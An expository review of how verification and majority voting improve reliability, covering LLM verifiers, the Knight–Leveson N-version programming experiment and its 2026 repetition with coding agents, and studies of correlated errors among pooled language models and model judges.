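At the mildest setting, a step with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 has a 45% chance of being accepted. If the system rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them, favouring those with higher scores. It writes several solutions this way and takes a majority vote. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic, the method had higher average accuracy than voting, reranking finished solutions or beam search.

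In the main experiment, however, a generator with 1.5 billion parameters relied on two models with 7 billion each, one to verify its work and one to predict success. Fadeeva and colleagues measured computation by the amount of text the generator wrote, which leaves out the work of these larger models. At the mildest setting, the system also reached its limit of five proposals in about 46% of steps, and in those cases its choice followed the scores only approximately.

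### Counting the cost of verification

Weaver's verifiers used far more compute than its generator. The full system used 35.35 exaFLOP per question, where one exaFLOP is 10^18 operations. Generating the 100 answers seems to have taken only about 1 exaFLOP. By that estimate, the verifiers used about 34 times as much compute as the generator, and the whole system used roughly 3,500 times as much as a single Llama answer. Neither the generator nor the verifier pool was small in the headline result, which used verifiers with up to 72 billion parameters.

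To reduce this compute, the team trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined scores. The model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and added only 0.57% to the compute used to generate the answers. However, training it required running all the verifiers on 80% of a benchmark's questions. When trained on only 5%, it scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 42.6% on GPQA, about the same as taking the first answer. The method therefore saves compute only for someone with many similar questions.

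*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) reduces the computation needed for verification in a different way. Most verifiers read an answer from the beginning, which repeats work the generator has already done. The HSRM verifier, which has about 2 million parameters, instead uses the generator's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes while writing) from the end of each reasoning step. It learns from 64 sampled solutions per training problem, labelled by their final answers.

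The team tested it on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3 generators of four sizes, having it choose from eight answers. It matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text-reading verifier in 15 of the 16 combinations of benchmark and generator. A 7-billion-parameter text-reading verifier was still better on the harder benchmarks, especially the AIME contest.

HSRM needs access to the generator's internals, which companies that sell models through an online service don't usually provide. It is also less independent than a separate verifier, because if the generator misunderstands a problem, its hidden states may reflect the error.

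Developers can also do the verification during training instead of each time the model is used. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer questions, judge its own answers repeatedly and train on those that passed every check. In the strongest setting, it wrote eight answers per question and judged each up to 15 times. With only one attempt per question, the trained model scored 10.0 points higher than the original on AIME 2026 and 6.7 points higher on HMMT, both mathematics competitions. The model judged its own answers, so this isn't external verification, but the filtering still mattered. On programming tasks, training on unfiltered answers made the model worse than it was before training.

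## Independently written programs: the Knight–Leveson experiment and its 2026 repetition

Weaver's calculations assume that verifiers make their mistakes independently. Software engineers had relied on a similar assumption since the 1970s, when they proposed *N-version programming* to make critical software more reliable. Several teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification, without talking to each other. The system runs every version on each input and uses the output that most of them give. If one version has a bug, the others should outvote it.

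If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million, and a majority vote among three versions fails on about three in a million. According to Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), advocates hoped that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. They also hoped that engineers could test two versions by comparing their outputs, without working out the right answers themselves. One proposal involved buying software by mail order from hobbyists. Pairs of separately written programs were already controlling wing flaps on the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the two programs disagreed.

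### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson designed an experiment to test the independence assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program receives up to 100 radar points, evaluates fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier experiment had used the same problem, so the researchers had already removed ambiguities from the specification.

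Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every version. All 27 versions ran on the same one million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests. The inputs represented unusual radar events, and the researchers estimated that a million of these corresponded to about twenty years of real operation.

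Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed about 700 times, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or on just under 1% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

To find out how many shared failures to expect by chance, Knight and Leveson used each version's observed failure rate, p_i. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on an input is

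P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

If the programs fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fail and P₁ is the probability that exactly one fails. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the blog *Shape of Code*, this gives about 127 such inputs in a million. The observed number was ten times as high, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

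The shared faults that the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities, so habits common to students at one university do not fully explain them. One fault came from geometry. Three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did.

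But the same mistake does not always cause the same failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that different logical errors could cause correlated failures, because some special cases are hard to handle in several parts of the program.

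### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three former students rejected the result. They argued that the programmers had followed a casual classroom process, that the testing was inadequate, and that the problem was too small to allow very different solutions. They also said their own experiments had gone better. Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

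The main UCLA comparison used six flight-control programs in six languages. The team had found 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a vote compares outputs, so the important question is whether programs fail on the same inputs, and UCLA had not published a test of that. A larger experiment led by NASA, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part, did publish such a test. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and its programs did not fail independently either.

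The published data supported Knight and Leveson on the quality of the programs. Their average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, although his test inputs may have been harder. They also doubted that more testing would have removed the shared faults. Shimeall and Leveson had found in a study of eight programs that extensive testing was unlikely to catch such faults, perhaps because testers overlook the same special cases as programmers.

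The critics pointed out that UCLA's specification was 64 pages long, while Knight and Leveson's was only six. But the longer document prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to produce different solutions.

Another objection was that when a majority of versions fail, they do no harm unless they all give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no answer when one is needed. Whether giving no answer is harmful depends on the use, since a railway signal can safely turn red but an aircraft has to keep flying. The distinction made no difference to their data, because counting votes separately on each of the 241 outputs gave identical results.

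Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this problem. The programs in their experiment were a few hundred lines long, and most of the programmers had little experience outside their degrees. The critics may have been right that a more disciplined process would reduce shared failures, but neither side had a controlled comparison of development methods on the same task.

### Why some inputs defeat many programs

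Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. On any one input, two versions fail independently, each with probability θ(x). Averaged over all inputs, a single version fails with probability E[θ], and two versions fail together with probability

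E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The variance can't be negative, so shared failures are at least as common as independence predicts. They match that prediction only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. A low failure rate is therefore not evidence that programs fail independently.

For example, suppose that 1% of inputs have θ = 0.1 and the rest have θ = 0. Each version then fails on 0.1% of inputs, and two versions fail together on 0.01%, a hundred times as often as under independence. A two-of-three vote fails with probability E[3θ² − 2θ³], which is 0.028%, compared with 0.0003% under independence. Voting therefore reduces the failure rate by a factor of about 3.6, instead of more than 300.

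The benefit of voting depends on how concentrated the failures are. In each row of this table, a single version fails on 0.1% of all inputs:

| Hard inputs, as a share of all inputs | Chance that a version fails on a hard input | Vote of three fails | Vote of five fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (all equally hard) | 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.000001% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.028% | 0.009% |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.100% | 0.100% |
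| 0.17% | 60% | 0.108% | 0.114% |

If more than half of all possible versions fail on an input, the majority is usually wrong, and adding versions makes this more likely. Eckhardt and Lee also constructed cases in which the best number of versions was seven, because further versions helped on the easier inputs but did more harm on the hardest ones. In another of their examples, single versions failed on 0.02% of inputs. If versions failed independently, five would have brought the failure rate below one in a billion, but because difficulty varied between inputs, it took seventeen. They chose these difficulty distributions for illustration, since almost no data existed.

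The theory also suggests a remedy. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that use different methods, so that inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for another. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure probabilities under two methods, two versions fail together with probability

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

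Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and then the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example above, if methods A and B each had trouble with 1% of inputs but not the same inputs, versions written with different methods would never fail together.

Methods that differ in this way are hard to find. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures. For instance, using a different programming language may change every line of a program without changing which geometric cases the programmer overlooks.

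### Three ordinary programs or one good one

Voting can still be worthwhile when failures are correlated. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several ordinary versions are more reliable than a single program built to the highest standard, and that they are cost-effective in the long run.

In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) tested this argument on the Knight–Leveson data. Averaged over all possible triples, a two-of-three vote failed about 37 times per million inputs, 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently at their published rates, the vote would have failed only about once per million inputs.

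Hatton's argument also depends on voting keeping its advantage as the individual programs improve. In the Knight–Leveson data, the advantage generally grew when the researchers removed the less reliable versions, but in the NASA data it mostly shrank. The vote was 64 times as reliable as a single version under one set of conditions, where a single version failed on 0.6% of inputs, but only twice as reliable under another, where it failed on 0.004%. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody could assume in advance that three versions would be the better investment.

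Aircraft makers also disagreed about whether to use separately written software. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used it in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Such mistakes affect every version, so a vote can't correct them.

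### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Language models have removed most of the cost of writing extra versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with the original specification. They used five agent systems (the software through which a model edits files and runs programs), 23 models, and three languages: Pascal, Python and Rust. They tested 69 combinations of agent, model and language, and each produced one program.

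Of these programs, 48 passed 200 random tests and ran on a common set of one million inputs. Twelve of the 21 rejected attempts did not produce the required program, five crashed, and four gave wrong outputs. As in 1986, a version failed if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected under independence. This ratio is lower than the tenfold excess of 1986, but one very unreliable version inflated the expected count. That version failed 10,469 times, so its failures would often have coincided with others by chance, and it accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected cases. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 shared failures, compared with about five expected under independence.

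Most of the shared failures came from one geometric error. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many of the programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees. Otherwise, the circumcircle is larger.

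The points (0,0), (4,0) and (2,0.5) all fit in a circle of radius 2 around (2,0), but their circumcircle has a radius of 4.25. If the specified radius is 3, the faulty program wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

This error appeared in all three languages and across several agents. Of the 146 pairs of faulty versions in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs written by different agents. A model that confuses the two circles can do so in any language. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, these nominally different methods had mostly the same hard inputs.

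Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity explains a smaller group of failures, in which programs measured an angle in two equivalent ways and rounding gave different answers near the limit. It explains the circle error less convincingly, because the question of whether points fit inside a circle is clear and the programs used the wrong formula.

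### What the vote corrected

Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three versions:

| | Single versions (48) | Groups of three (17,296) |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

They regard this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, the threefold improvement is much smaller than the 19-fold one in the 1986 data, and over half of the single-version failures came from the worst version. The other versions failed 173 times on average. Voting is good at removing the effects of one unusually bad program, because few others share its errors.

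Voting was much less effective against the circle error. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 versions failing on the same 419 inputs and two other versions sharing ten failures of another kind. In that case, 5,406 of the 17,296 groups of three would contain at least two of the 18 versions, which would outvote any correct program and make the group fail 419 times. Another 46 groups would contain the pair with ten shared failures. These failures would produce the reported average of 130.99 per group and explain why the worst group still failed 419 times.

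On those 419 inputs, a random version was wrong 37.5% of the time and a random group of three about 31%. Even five versions drawn from the same population would be wrong about 28% of the time, by Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The 1986 failures were less concentrated. At most eight of the 27 human-written programs failed on the same input, and that many failed on only two inputs, so a correct majority was usually available.

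A better acceptance test would have helped more than a vote among three programs. Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed, including all 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent, so a user who could identify one of these would not have needed two others to vote with it. The 200 acceptance tests were too few to identify one. A version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and catching it with 99% probability would take about 11,000. One well-chosen test with a flat triangle could also catch it.

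Both approaches require someone to know the right output. Comparing two versions doesn't, but it misses any error they share. Two versions picked at random from the 48 would both be among the 18 with the circle error about 14% of the time. Comparison can also find inputs worth checking. A correct and a faulty version disagree on all 419 inputs, and a person needs to examine only one of them to discover the error.

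The experiment used one small specification and one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so another run could give different counts. The average generated program failed about half as often as the average student program of 1986. This doesn't show that agents now write more reliable software than people, because later studies of human programmers also found much lower error rates, according to *Shape of Code*.

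Generated versions can also protect against faults outside the program's own logic. In *Galápagos*, Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite 30 functions from real software in different ways. They kept a variant only if it passed the project's tests and a formal tool showed that it was equivalent to the original. The 234 resulting variants could guard against compiler bugs, which often depend on how the source code is written. The method can't correct a mistake in the original function, because every accepted variant has to reproduce the original's behaviour.

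### Voting on 224 contest problems

In July, a broader study by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems, chosen to be neither trivial nor nearly impossible. For each problem, each model wrote five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompts. One prompt asked only for a solution, another for step-by-step reasoning, and the third for an unconventional approach.

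The team discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. For each problem, it ran the rest on ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 tests of extreme or unusual cases. About two thirds of program pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on the ordinary tests, and 72% did on the extreme or unusual cases.

Nogueira and colleagues then compared the actual gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have produced:

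gain captured = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members).

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. If the programs had failed independently, a vote of five would have reached roughly 0.95. The actual gains were 43% of the gain expected under independence for three programs and 44% for five.

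Mixing models made the most difference:

| What the three programs had in common | Share of the possible gain captured |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same language | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% |
| Same prompt | 41% |
| Different prompts | 44% |

With five programs from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Extra attempts by one model tend to repeat its mistakes, which limits what a user can get from repeated sampling without a verifier. Even asking for an unconventional solution had little effect on which tests the programs failed.

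The choice of models also mattered. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least correlated failures, captured 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five. Voting among five programs from two weaker models, Ministral-3-14B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, was slightly less reliable than the average program in the group. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, this can happen if most of the programs fail on the same inputs.

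No combination of models did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had an average reliability of 0.98, while the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. A user who can measure each model's reliability beforehand may therefore get better results from the best model alone than from a vote that includes weaker ones.

Code that looks different can still contain the same fault. The researchers read about 650 partly correct programs for 15 of the problems. In one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake. They used overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored how the values were arranged. In other problems, the programs failed together because they were too slow on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with one such fault, and the strongest models wrote none.

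In calculating independence, Nogueira and colleagues treat all tests of a problem as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's argument implies that some excess shared failures would therefore appear even if the models had only the problem in common. The user loses the same gain whatever the cause, but the study can't show how much of the loss comes from difficult inputs and how much from similarities between models. It also did not include the largest frontier models. Contest problems have precise specifications, so the researchers expect shared failures to be at least as common in ordinary software, where several models can misread the same vague request. Models also share errors in question answering.

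## Pooling language models: a study of 67 models that fail together

Many users now have access to dozens of language models and can combine them instead of relying on one. They can take a majority vote, use a *router*, which picks a model for each question, or use a *cascade*, which starts with a cheap model and moves to a better one if the first model's confidence seems low. These methods help only if the models fail on different questions. Chen (2026) measured how often this happens among 67 models from 21 providers in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* The pool ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small models that anyone can download.

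The models answered competition mathematics questions and graduate-level science questions, and 18 of them also wrote programs for hard contest problems. Software graded nearly all the answers by comparing them with a key or running the code on tests. An earlier version of the grader had misjudged the accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick, a wordy model, by 26 percentage points, so Chen regraded everything.

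### The all-wrong rate sets a ceiling

A pool's *all-wrong rate* is the share of questions that every model in it gets wrong. A router, vote or cascade returns an answer that one of the models gave, so its accuracy cannot exceed one minus this rate. A perfect verifier reaches this ceiling because it selects a correct answer whenever at least one model gives one. The ceiling is therefore the pool's sample coverage with one attempt per model. It does not apply to a system in which one model reads the others' answers and writes a new one.

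On MATH-500, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 questions (5.2%), so perfect selection among their answers would score 94.8%. That is 11.2 points above the best single model, which scored 83.6%. With only 17 such questions, the all-wrong rate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

Grading errors may account for some of the 17 all-wrong questions. If a grader fails to recognise a correct answer because of how it is written, it may reject that answer from every model. The top score of 83.6% is surprisingly low, since the older o3-mini scored 94.4% on MATH500 in the Weaver experiment. Chen used only some of the questions and left out models built to reason at length, which may explain part of the difference.

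A company can use the ceiling to decide whether to build a router. Suppose its best model is right on 95% of a sample of the company's own questions, and the sample shows with high confidence that at least 3% of such questions get a wrong answer from every model. Routing can then add at most two percentage points, which the company can compare with the cost of a router.

### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

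Researchers usually describe a pool by how strongly the errors of two models correlate, averaged over all pairs. Chen shows that with three or more models, this information does not determine the all-wrong rate. For example, suppose each of three models errs on 20% of questions and each pair errs together on 5%. Both of these pools fit that description:

| Share of questions | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
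| All three models right | 50% | 55% |
| Exactly one wrong | 45% | 30% |
| Exactly two wrong | 0% | 15% |
| All three wrong | 5% | 0% |
| Perfect verifier right | 95% | 100% |
| Majority vote right | 95% | 85% |

The correlation between any two models' errors is about 0.06 in both pools. With a perfect verifier, pool B is better because at least one of its models is always correct. With a majority vote, pool A is better because the vote is wrong on at most 5% of questions, compared with up to 15% in pool B, where the rate depends on how often the two mistaken models give the same answer. The better pool therefore depends on whether the user has good tests or relies on voting, and pairwise correlations would not help them choose.

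Chen also tested how far pairwise correlations underestimate the rate at which all the models are wrong together. A standard statistical model assumes that each question has a hidden difficulty common to all the language models, that each language model adds its own random variation, and that both follow bell curves. Fitted to the average pairwise correlation on MATH-500, it predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1%. The observed rate was about 2.5 times as high, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4 times. A version fitted as closely as possible to each of the 2,211 pairs predicted 2.3%, so averaging the correlations was not the main reason for the underestimate.

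The gap grows with the size of the pool. For pairs the prediction was right, and it became steadily worse as Chen added models. A small group of questions that defeat everyone would have this effect. If 5% of questions defeat every model and each model independently errs on 10% of the others, the all-wrong rate for m models is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^m.

The rate at which every model in the pool fails is 5.95% for two models and never falls below 5%, however large the pool. Under the bell-curve model, the rate keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows, because some language model eventually gets even the hardest question right by luck.

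### Code and open-ended science

The other tests had smaller pools and fewer questions:

| Questions | Models | All wrong | 95% interval | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programming | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 2.6% to 17.6% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | below 3% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 (12.7%) | 6.2% to 22.0% | 87.3% |

In programming, the best single model solved 82.5% of problems, so perfect selection could have added 9.6 points. Broken tests are unlikely to explain the five shared failures, because Chen kept only problems where a known correct solution passed the tests. The all-wrong rate was again higher than pairwise correlations predicted, by a factor of about three.

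The 100% ceiling for multiple-choice science is weak evidence of the models' knowledge. Each question has four options, so if 52 models guessed at random, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is about three in ten million. When Chen removed the options and asked for free responses, every model failed on the same eighth of the questions.

The size of that effect is uncertain. Five language models graded the free responses by majority vote. Requiring every judge to accept an answer raises the all-wrong rate to 24.1%, and requiring only one lowers it to 3.8%. The free-response pool was also much smaller, which gave it fewer chances to include a correct answer. Still, a high ceiling on a multiple-choice test is poor evidence that a pool will contain the right answer when no options are given.

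### Routers and votes in practice

None of the four routers Chen tested came close to perfect selection. The test used 15 models and a mixture of mostly easy benchmarks, on which the best model scored 92.3% and perfect selection would have scored 96.7%. A simple router trained on the wording of the questions captured 9% of the possible gain, which is indistinguishable from zero. Two more sophisticated routers did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, received a description of each model's strengths and sent every question to the model with the best overall score.

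Chen's explanation is that it is hard to predict from a question's wording which model will be right when the good ones disagree. The 67-model runs did not store the text of the questions, so nobody has tested a router on the larger pool.

A cascade had better information because it used the cheap model's answers. GPT-5-nano answered each question five times, and the system passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 if those answers disagreed too much. On questions not used to set the disagreement threshold, this scored 11.4 points higher than sending Opus a random selection of questions at the same cost.

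Voting usually lowered accuracy compared with the best model in the group. Two weaker models can outvote a strong one. Across all 455 groups of three from the 15 models, the vote scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member on the harder benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and 2 points below on the easier mixture. Among models of similar accuracy, a vote of three different models beat a vote of three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro, but a similar test on MATH-500 showed no significant gain.

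*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. Among the models that missed a question, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option.

The 15 models averaged about 75%, so the vote clearly beat a typical model. But if models of that accuracy had failed independently, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to shared errors, but the wide range of abilities probably contributed too, since the weakest model scored 57.7% and its vote counted as much as Gemini's.

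Only five questions were missed by all 15 models, and some of these were flawed. One depended on a government resolution that the models had not been given, and the team classed another as ambiguous. In two more, the expected answer was a "both" or "none" option, which models tend to avoid. An all-wrong rate therefore partly reflects flaws in the benchmark, which matter most when the rate is low.

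Other recent comparisons also found little benefit from voting. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote of 12 models scored 88.0% on medical questions, while the best single model scored 88.3% at about a tenth of the price. The best committee the researchers found with hindsight had four models and scored 89.4%, at 3.1 times the price of the best single model. *BioEVAL* (2026) reports a larger gain on bioengineering questions, from 90.0% to 92.5%, for a committee that included a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. But the researchers chose that committee using the same questions they scored it on, so they treat the gain as an upper limit.

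### Models that choose the same wrong answer

The all-wrong rate doesn't show whether the models gave the same wrong answer, which matters for a vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this mainly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349.

On the first leaderboard, Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, run by Hugging Face, most questions had ten options, so random agreement would have been about 13%, but the models agreed 42% of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement would arise between any two test-takers.

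Sharing a developer raised models' agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm, after allowing for accuracy and the other characteristics in the analysis. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. One pair, from Google and Writer, had no publicly known connection, yet gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

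Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They calculated how often two models agree beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A value of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but Chen's results show shared failures persist in newer pools.

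### Models as judges

A judge's verdicts can also depend on how much it resembles the model it checks. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

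Using a judge from another company is therefore not enough to remove the bias, since models from different companies can also be similar. The study shows only a correlation. Proving a cause would require making a model less similar to the judge without changing its ability, which nobody yet knows how to do.

Judges also have trouble assessing models stronger than themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers as the key for grading others and found that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake itself, and rejects a correct answer that it could not have found. This seriously limits the use of a weak model to pick out a strong model's rare insights.

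Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On the main dataset, MNLI, the average correlation φ between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

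The vote barely beat the best single judge on one dataset and lost to it on the others:

| Task | Vote of nine | Best single judge | Vote expected under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is likelier? (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
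| Which response is better? (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and split between two wrong answers on the rest. They were unanimous on 319 items, so a unanimous verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

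For the first three tasks, "wrong" means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators themselves disagreed. Some errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

Changing the prompt had almost no effect, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting the judges' votes did not help much. One method estimated each judge's reliability from its agreement with the others, as Weaver does, and scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly below the plain vote. The best stable method on any dataset closed only 11% of the gap between the actual vote's accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent.

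### Choosing models that err differently

Picking judges from different companies may do little to stop them accepting the same false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* with 15 downloadable models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

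The reason is that shared acceptance also depends on how often each model errs. If two judges have false acceptance rates f₁ and f₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

f₁f₂ + ρ√[f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)].

With both error rates at 20%, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this probability from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while keeping ρ at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%. A more accurate judge may therefore be a better choice than one whose errors are less correlated.

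Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They give each judge two contradictory claims separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater than 72. If two judges accept both claims, they share at least one error. The check can't catch judges that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because judges that are right also accept one claim and reject the other.

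A model's family also doesn't reliably predict how it will err. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Measuring the models' errors directly is more reliable, but it requires questions with known answers.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to measure how different models are without an answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using file-compression software. The software exploits repeated patterns, so two models' responses shrink more when compressed together if they have patterns in common. The researchers removed the part of this effect that length and character frequencies explain, and based their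 measure on the remainder.

From the 501,942 possible groups of five, they selected the 200 most diverse and compared them with equally accurate groups on ten benchmarks. A group answered a question only if at least three of its members agreed:

| Per 100 questions | Equally accurate groups | Most diverse groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71.6 | 72.4 |
| Wrong answers | 12.7 | 11.4 |

Choosing for diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten and added less than one correct answer per 100 questions. The best member of the diverse groups answered 84.7 questions correctly, far more than the vote. This is partly because the vote left about 16 questions unanswered, but returning the most common answer whenever there was one still gave only 78.1 correct. However, finding the best member requires labelled questions, which this method of choosing a diverse group doesn't need.

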